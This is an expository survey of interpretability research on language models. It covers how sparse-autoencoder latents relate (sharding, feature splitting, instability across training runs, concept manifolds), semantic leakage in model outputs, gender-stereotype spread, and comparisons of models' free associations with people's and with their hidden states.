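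Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents from a small model, Pythia-160M. One responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21, and in a sample of text the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their decoder directions, however, have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either one to hidden states where neither latent was active changed the model's output in almost the same way. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding. They also give the hypothetical case of a dictionary that splits the concept of colour into several latents, each active only in certain contexts.

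Training an SAE discourages duplicate encoders but not duplicate decoders. If two latents were always active together and equally strongly, a single latent pointing along the sum of their decoder directions could replace both, with the same reconstruction and usually a lower penalty. Training has no similar pressure against two latents that add the same direction in different contexts. About 21% of the pairs with closely aligned decoders were active in largely separate places. The quarter of latents that contribute most to total activity had about 1.6 times as many neighbours with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as the average latent.

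How to interpret closeness between latents also depends on the layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared encoder directions with a model's embeddings to see which input tokens activate a latent, and decoder directions with its unembeddings to see which output tokens the latent makes more probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, many encoder directions in the first layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. The share of decoder directions that matched a coherent group of output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Two latents with close decoder directions therefore often make similar next words more probable if they are near the end of the model, but in an early layer this closeness reveals little about the output.

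### How well similarity matches meaning

Zhang and Wang tested whether latents with similar decoder directions also have similar meanings. For each latent, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly and had a language model briefly describe what the passages had in common. They turned each description into a vector and compared these vectors for 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs, all trained on small language models.

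On average, the descriptions became steadily more alike as decoder similarity rose, and the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. But the rank correlation over all pairs was only 0.42, so decoder similarity accounts for about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in how the pairs rank by similarity of description. It is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair, though it is useful for comparing many pairs at once.

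The other 82% probably has several sources, although Zhang and Wang did not measure how much each contributes. Some of it must be measurement error, since one model summarised a few passages in a sentence and another turned that sentence into a vector. Some probably arises because the descriptions cover what activates a latent, which depends on the encoder, and not the latent's effect, which depends on the decoder. The latents for "the" and "whose" would therefore get different descriptions even though they have almost the same effect. Conversely, latents for different days of the week can have similar descriptions but point in different directions. Only part of the rest would be unexpected associations, or accidental overlaps between features that share too few dimensions.

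### Dictionaries of different sizes

The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it changes the ranking of neighbours. The ten nearest neighbours of one San Francisco latent in the largest dictionary could all be the other San Francisco latents. A concept associated with San Francisco that ranked third in the smallest dictionary might then rank thirteenth, although Claude itself had not changed.

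Larger dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025) took latents from a large SAE for GPT-2 and inserted them one at a time into a smaller SAE. If a latent's cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7, inserting it usually improved the reconstruction, which suggests that it carried new information. If the similarity was higher, inserting it usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE added the same information twice. In the map of Claude, a group of earthquake latents appeared near the bridge in the two larger dictionaries but had no counterpart in the smallest.

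Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, so splitting cannot explain every difference between them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even if colour and shape are independent.

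A larger SAE can create neighbours by giving combinations such as "blue square" their own latents. Suppose all the colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the latent for "blue square" points halfway between blue and square. Its cosine similarity is then 0.71 with blue and with square, and 0.5 with the latent for "blue circle". The small SAE has only the six latents for single colours and shapes, and no two of them are close. To break latents down into their components, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The Einstein latent may lie close to one for Berlin simply because both contain a component for Germany.

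The same pressure could merge two features that usually occur together, as in the earlier example of a single "joyful vermilion" latent. Leask and colleagues found combined latents, which makes this plausible, but they did not test it on features known to be correlated. If an SAE merged joy and vermilion, there would be no separate latents to compare, so a list of neighbours would omit the strongest possible link between them.

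### Different random starts

Even SAEs of the same size differ in the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one between the two SAEs, choosing the matches that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both gave the same match and both cos similarities were at least 0.7.

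Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs with an older design were more stable.

Many of the latents without a counterpart had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A neighbour that appears in only one SAE may therefore be real. But if 30% of latents recur in another SAE and the two members of a pair recur independently, both will recur only about 9% of the time, so most pairs found in one SAE could not be looked up in another.

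If an overlap disappears when researchers train a new SAE on the same language model, the change comes from how the SAE divides up the model's hidden states, which are the same as before. Retraining the language model, by contrast, can expose accidental overlaps in the model itself.

### Concepts that vary continuously

An SAE describes hidden states with separate directions, but some concepts vary smoothly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for days, years, temperatures, colours and other concepts each lay on a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Colours, for example, formed a bowl-like surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness varying along another dimension.

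The five kinds of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained used many partly redundant latents, most of which responded to only part of a surface. In principle, a few latents could have spanned the whole colour surface and described every colour by different amounts of the same directions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

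Latents for parts of the same concept need not point in similar directions. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day of the week and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The cosine similarity is 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday, -0.22 between Monday and Wednesday, and -0.90 between Monday and Thursday. Someone searching for Monday's nearest neighbours would find Tuesday and Sunday but could easily miss Thursday.

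Bhalla and colleagues tested this problem with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, using five measures to sort them into groups. Decoder similarity failed to separate the three concepts. The probability that one latent is active when another is active worked much better. So did a statistical model that estimates, for each pair of latents, whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other after allowing for all the others:

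p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J(i, j) s(i) s(j) + Σ k(i) s(i))

Here s(i) is 1 if latent i is active and -1 if it is not, the first sum runs over all pairs, and k(i) accounts for how often latent i is active overall. A positive J(i, j) means the two latents tend to be active together. A negative J(i, j) means they tend not to be, as with latents for Monday and Thursday if each responded to only one day. Either kind of link can show that two latents belong to the same concept.

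This may also explain why autoencoders trained from different random starts disagree. A circle or a surface can be cut into pieces in many ways, and these can reconstruct the hidden states equally well. The nearest thing to a "vermilion latent" may therefore be one latent that covers a range of reds and oranges, or several that each respond to only some mentions of the colour.

### What an unexpected neighbour can mean

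Suppose an SAE has a latent for joy and one for vermilion, and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This could mean that the model links the two concepts, or that the vermilion latent responds to bright colours in general. Both latents could also contain a component for something else, such as poetry. They could even be fragments of one concept that the researcher labelled differently after seeing a few examples.

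A claim that two features are unexpectedly close is much stronger if it holds in SAEs with different random initialisations and dictionary sizes. Researchers should also examine a wide range of text that activates each latent, not just the passages that activate it most. Comparing the hidden states for joy and vermilion directly, with control pairs, avoids using a dictionary. The same checks would help test the link that Minegishi and colleagues reported between insecure code and toxic language. Their result is more reliable than one based on a single pair because they averaged over many latents in five models, but an SAE that splits toxic language into more latents could change the average.

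Measuring a change during a model's training is harder still, because an SAE's directions are fixed once the SAE is trained. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on sentences about joy and vermilion and then applies the old SAE, the latents for these concepts may become more or less active, but the angle between their directions cannot change. A new SAE could have different angles just because it started from different random weights. The crosscoders used in checkpoint studies reduce this problem.

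### Steering as a test

Steering a model along a latent's decoder direction can show whether the latent affects what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

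Such large changes are a poor test of whether two neighbours are connected. If the decoder directions of joy and vermilion have a cosine of 0.5, steering towards joy also pushes the hidden state towards vermilion, and this overlap alone may make the model write about vermilion. A researcher could check this by subtracting half the vermilion direction from the joy direction and steering with the result, which is perpendicular to vermilion. If vermilion still became more probable, later layers would have to connect the two concepts.

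Switching off a latent on text that naturally activates it keeps the model closer to its normal state. Liu and Deng did this for latents whose decoder directions matched a coherent group of tokens. They measured how much the score of the best-matching token changed, and compared this with the change from switching off another latent of matched strength. The matching latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. For joy and vermilion, the equivalent test would be to switch off the joy latent in sentences about joy and see whether the probability of vermilion falls more than that of other colours.

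Latents that look alike can have different effects. In a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two latents for green became active. Both responded to similar text and directly promoted similar output tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

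The two latents had different effects because they were connected to different later latents. The one that changed the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, while the other was connected mainly to latents for hex codes, which specify colours in computer programs. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue. A single failed steering test does not show that a neighbour is irrelevant, because the same latent may affect the answer to a different prompt.

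Goel, Kauvar and Turner then assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to be the right one. On this scale, 0 means that Opus always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each latent | Average position of the right latent |
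|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it, plus later latents it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The text that activates a latent, which most descriptions of latents are based on, was hardly better than chance at telling these similar latents apart. Information about connections helped, but the ranking was still far from reliable. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten groups.

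### The tools in late 2026

SAEs are still in use, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* introduced a variant called turn-averaged SAEs. But researchers disagree about whether models need such a decomposition at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and one of the paper's main results concerns an image model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found randomly chosen neurons much harder to interpret than SAE latents. If Cammarata is right, researchers could look for related concepts among a model's own neurons, which do not depend on an SAE's random starting weights.

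Large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described the move of Google DeepMind's interpretability team towards more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor their internal activity.

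According to Lindsey, translating this activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Such a translation might show that a hidden state contains both joy and vermilion, but it would not measure the angle between the two concepts.

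## Evidence from what models say: leakage and free association

Researchers can study a model's associations by changing a word in the prompt and comparing the answers, even when the model's weights are secret, as with GPT-4o. This measures whether mentioning one concept makes another more probable in the output. It cannot show which layer connects the two concepts or whether their vectors are similar. Unlike priming, the effects described here last only as long as the prompt.

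### The person who likes yellow

GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage, because an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the meaning of what the model writes. Sometimes the leaked meaning is one the word doesn't have in the prompt. After a prompt about a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle.

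Yellow and school buses often appear together in ordinary text, so the association is easy to predict, but it is odd that it determines the job a model gives a stranger.

To measure leakage, Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts, each with an irrelevant concept, and paired them with control prompts that leave the concept out. The control for the first example is "He works as a". They then checked which of the two answers was more similar to the concept. A pair scores 1 if the answer to the full prompt is more similar, 0 if the control answer is, and 0.5 if they are equally similar. The leakage rate is the average score as a percentage, so a model that ignored the concepts would get about 50%. With invented control answers and similarities, four pairs might look like this:

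| Concept | Control answer | Similarity | Answer with concept | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | teacher | 0.15 | school bus driver | 0.40 | 1 |
| koalas | pizza | 0.10 | eucalyptus leaves | 0.55 | 1 |
| green | teacher | 0.15 | software engineer | 0.11 | 0 |
| mice | pizza | 0.12 | pizza | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The leakage rate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. It depends on how often an answer moves towards the concept, not on how far, so the result for yellow would be the same if the second similarity were 0.16 instead of 0.40.

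The cosine similarities come from separate models that turn text into vectors, not from the tested model's own vectors. A high leakage rate therefore describes the tested model's output. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) objects that comparing a single word with a whole sentence in this way is ill-defined. The paper studies a related effect, in which emotional but irrelevant text in the prompt changes the tone of the answer.

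### Results by model, temperature and language

All 13 models that Gonen and colleagues tested leaked. The table gives the rates for some of them, using three ways to measure similarity:

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.1 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
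| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

A rate of 77% would result if the concept affected 54% of the answers and the rest split evenly by chance. The choice of measure matters more than the choice of model, and it changes GPT-4's rate by 23 points.

Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions leaked more than versions without this training. Gonen and colleagues suggest that this training rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher".

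Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The program divides every token's score by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

P(y) ∝ exp(score(y) / T)

A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is 55 times as probable at a temperature of 0.5, 7.4 times at 1 and 2.7 times at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. The Llama models leaked most at 0, so the leaked word is often the most probable one. The GPT models showed no clear trend with temperature.

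Leakage also occurs in other languages. When people judged GPT-4o's answers to prompts in Hebrew, Chinese, and mixtures of each with English, leakage rates ranged from 70.6% to 78.4%. When a prompt mentioned koalas in Hebrew and asked in English about the favourite food, the answer was still eucalyptus leaves. Such mixed sentences are rare in ordinary text, so the link probably depends on what the words mean, not just on which tokens occur together.

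### Smaller models

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less because they learn fewer associations. The study used four Qwen2.5 models and added 720 prompts about colours to the original 109. These were the rates for the colour prompts:

| Parameters | BERTScore | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 77.4 | 80.3 |
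| 7 billion | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest of the four models, with 3 billion parameters, leaked least, but the trend with model size is unreliable. This model often just repeated the colour, for example describing candles as tangerine orange after a mention of tangerine orange icing. On the original prompts, it had the highest leakage rate of the four by BERTScore and the lowest by SentenceBERT.

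A model that makes little use of the earlier sentence appears to leak little, because a pair scores 0.5 when the model gives the same answer with and without the concept. A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model's associations are weak. The smallest model continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. The largest mentioned a ghostly figure at the black house and a squirrel at the brown one. Smilga argues that leakage like the largest model's can make a text richer and more coherent.

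### When the concept belongs to someone else

A model might write "school bus driver" because it is trying to build a consistent picture of one person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation with 246 concept prompts from 21 categories. They wrote each prompt in three versions:

- Same person, with pronouns: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- Same person, with a name: "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
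- Different people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

If leakage came only from building a picture of Henry, it should disappear when the question is about Michael. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All nine models still had leakage rates well above 50% in the third version, and four of them leaked more when the people were different than when they were the same. They conclude that a concept can influence the answer just by being in the prompt, whichever person it describes.

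The control for the third version is only "Michael's favorite food is". It does not mention Henry or any animal, so some of the leakage could come from adding any sentence about animals rather than from koalas in particular. A stricter test would replace koalas with pandas and check whether the answer changes from eucalyptus to bamboo.

### From koalas to gender bias

If a concept can affect answers about someone it doesn't belong to, stereotypes might spread the same way. Chen and colleagues collected 124 concepts with a gender stereotype, such as cosmetics stores, ballet, hardware stores and wrestling. In the direct condition, a person engaged with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the person only came across it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). In the control prompts, the person shopped at "some store" or walked down the street. The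 models had to give the person's likely gender.

In the indirect condition, concepts stereotyped as female raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct condition.

The researchers also examined the next-token probabilities of four open models immediately after the first sentence. They added up the probabilities of female tokens such as "She" to get P(F), did the same for male tokens to get P(M), and calculated

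shift = log [P(F) / P(M)] with the concept − log [P(F) / P(M)] in the control

They reversed the sign for male concepts, so a positive shift is always towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one. If male tokens were twice as probable as female ones after the control sentence, a shift of 0.66 would make the two almost equally probable. In the indirect condition, the average shift was towards the stereotype for 119 of the 124 concepts.

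Neutral control concepts, such as a coffee shop, also shifted the probabilities slightly towards female tokens in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23. This shift largely cancels out in the average over female and male concepts, but it affects the figures for each group.

Chen and colleagues checked their labels against GloVe, an old set of word vectors, by comparing each concept with female and male words, as in a vector association test. All 124 labels agreed with the result. The direction of an association in GloVe therefore nearly always matched its direction in the output of newer models. But the researchers chose the concepts because they are stereotypes, so this agreement does not show that closer vectors cause a larger shift.

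### Whether the word is really irrelevant

Leakage is an error only if the earlier word should not have influenced the continuation. Someone who reads "He likes yellow" may assume that the writer mentioned the colour for a reason, and making him a school bus driver gives one. Writers of stories and jokes often rely on this assumption, and models learn from their texts. On this view, the model is continuing the text in a way that connects its sentences.

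Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger relation than one would expect in natural text, but they compared the answers with answers to a shorter prompt, not with natural text. The people in their study judged which of two answers was more closely related to the concept but did not complete the prompts themselves, so the study does not show how often people would have written "school bus driver". The researchers acknowledge that it is debatable whether leakage is surprising. They also note that it resembles semantic priming, in which people recognise "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor".

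The prompts about Henry and Michael rule out the explanation that the model is describing a single person, but it may still be treating neighbouring sentences as connected. Gemini sometimes called a prompt about horses a trick question and explained how horses eat, as if the animal were the real subject. Some of the indirect gender prompts may also contain real evidence, because they describe people who saw an online advertisement for a shop or mentioned a friend with a certain job. Advertisers often target people by gender, and people have more friends of their own gender.

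Relevance explains the idioms less well, because a reader who understands "cold feet" has no reason to think about feet. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the leakage test to a word that a model is told to hide while it writes an unrelated creative text. A second model then tries to detect the word's influence. The paper calls this influence involuntary. A model that had only misjudged what was relevant should be able to follow the instruction. However, telling a model to hide a word also draws attention to it. Giving people the same prompts and measuring their leakage rate would test the relevance explanation more directly.

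### The first words that come to mind

Psychologists have long studied associations by giving people a cue and asking for the first words it brings to mind. The largest English collection, the Small World of Words, contains the answers of about 80,000 people to more than 12,000 cues, with three words from each of 100 people per cue. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave the same cues to three language models, 100 times each. They linked each cue to its answers, left out links that occurred only once, and compared the links between words that appeared in both the human and the model data:

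| Source | Distinct answers in all | Human links missing from the model's data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | – |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 70% |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 69% |
| Claude Haiku | 15,275 | 84% |

The counts include nonsense, such as words from the instructions run together, so Llama's high count does not necessarily mean that its answers are as varied as people's. Abramski and colleagues also did not report the temperature.

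Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, therefore collected new answers to 490 of the cues at four temperatures. They counted the distinct first answers to each cue and measured how typical the answers were. An answer's typicality is how many standard deviations more popular it is among people than the average human answer to the same cue.

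| Source | Temperature | Distinct answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

For the cue "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", and the rest gave 29 other answers. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered "sand" every time. Raising the temperature made Mistral's and Llama's answers more varied, but mostly by adding words that people rarely give. No setting matched people on both measures. Rodriguez and colleagues liken Qwen to a single typical person rather than a population.

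In *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran more than a million trials with each of two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a person of a certain age, gender and education. The models' answers reflected how closely words are related almost as well as people's did, but they were less varied and did not fully reproduce the differences between groups of people.

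The missing answers include many of the unexpected ones. In Slovene, one person responded to the word for truth ("resnica") with "no diaper" ("ni plenica"), which rhymes with it. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared human answers to 40 emotional words with those of three models and found an overlap of 14 to 23%. Even two groups of people seldom overlap by more than 40%, so the low figures partly reflect how varied people's answers are. The models rarely answered with an opposite, and their answers to negative words were more negative than people's. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports that people link words by sound more often than models do in chains of associations.

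The wording of the question can also determine which associations appear. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked people and two models what abstract pictures brought to mind. The models' answers were less varied than people's at every temperature. When GPT-4o mini answered as a man or as a woman, a classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. When the model predicted what men or women would answer, the figure rose to 84.9%. The corresponding figures for people were 53.8% and 74.8%. The model's weights were the same in both tasks, so a test that used only the first question would have missed the stereotype.

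### Do the answers match distances inside the model?

Zhang and Ma (2026) warn in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that people and models can give similar answers from different internal representations. Repeated answers also reveal little about the words ranked second or third. A model that always answers "sand" to "beach" may also have "sea" and "towel" close to "beach" in its hidden states.

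*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models' answers on two tasks with their hidden states, using 5,000 common nouns as cues. In free association, a model gave five words for each cue and repeated this 126 times. In forced choice, it saw the cue with 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to it. Showing each cue once with every other noun took 313 trials per cue.

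The researchers represented each cue by its list of answers, weighted by a version of PMI, and calculated the cosine between every two lists. Using representational similarity analysis, they then compared these cosines with those between the same words' hidden states, after subtracting the mean. The table gives the average correlation with a model's hidden states over all layers and models, along with three comparisons:

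| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Free association thus revealed no more about a model's hidden states than word vectors from an unrelated program did. It accounted for only about 3% of the variation (0.18²), compared with about 18% for forced choice. On average, only about one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was also among its five nearest by forced choice.

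Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks mainly to noise. In free association, a model can answer with any word, so two cues seldom share many answers, and most cosines are close to zero. Forced choice makes the model compare words that it would never mention spontaneously. Their similarity measure may also matter, because it counts two cues as close if they lead to the same answers, as coffee and tea might. Coffee and cup need not be close, even if "cup" is the first answer to "coffee".

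Free association is also a poor way to detect a link as unlikely as the one between joy and vermilion. If a model gives vermilion once in every 10,000 answers to joy, a sample of 630 answers will probably not include it. Even if training made that answer ten times as probable, a sample of that size would miss it about half the time. In a forced-choice test, a researcher could offer vermilion alongside many different sets of words, before and after training, and check whether the model picks it more often for joy than for grief.

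Schiekiera and colleagues report correlational results. They propose changing selected hidden states and checking whether the model's choices change as predicted. The leakage studies did not examine the tested models' hidden states, so it is unknown whether words leak more when their vectors are closer.
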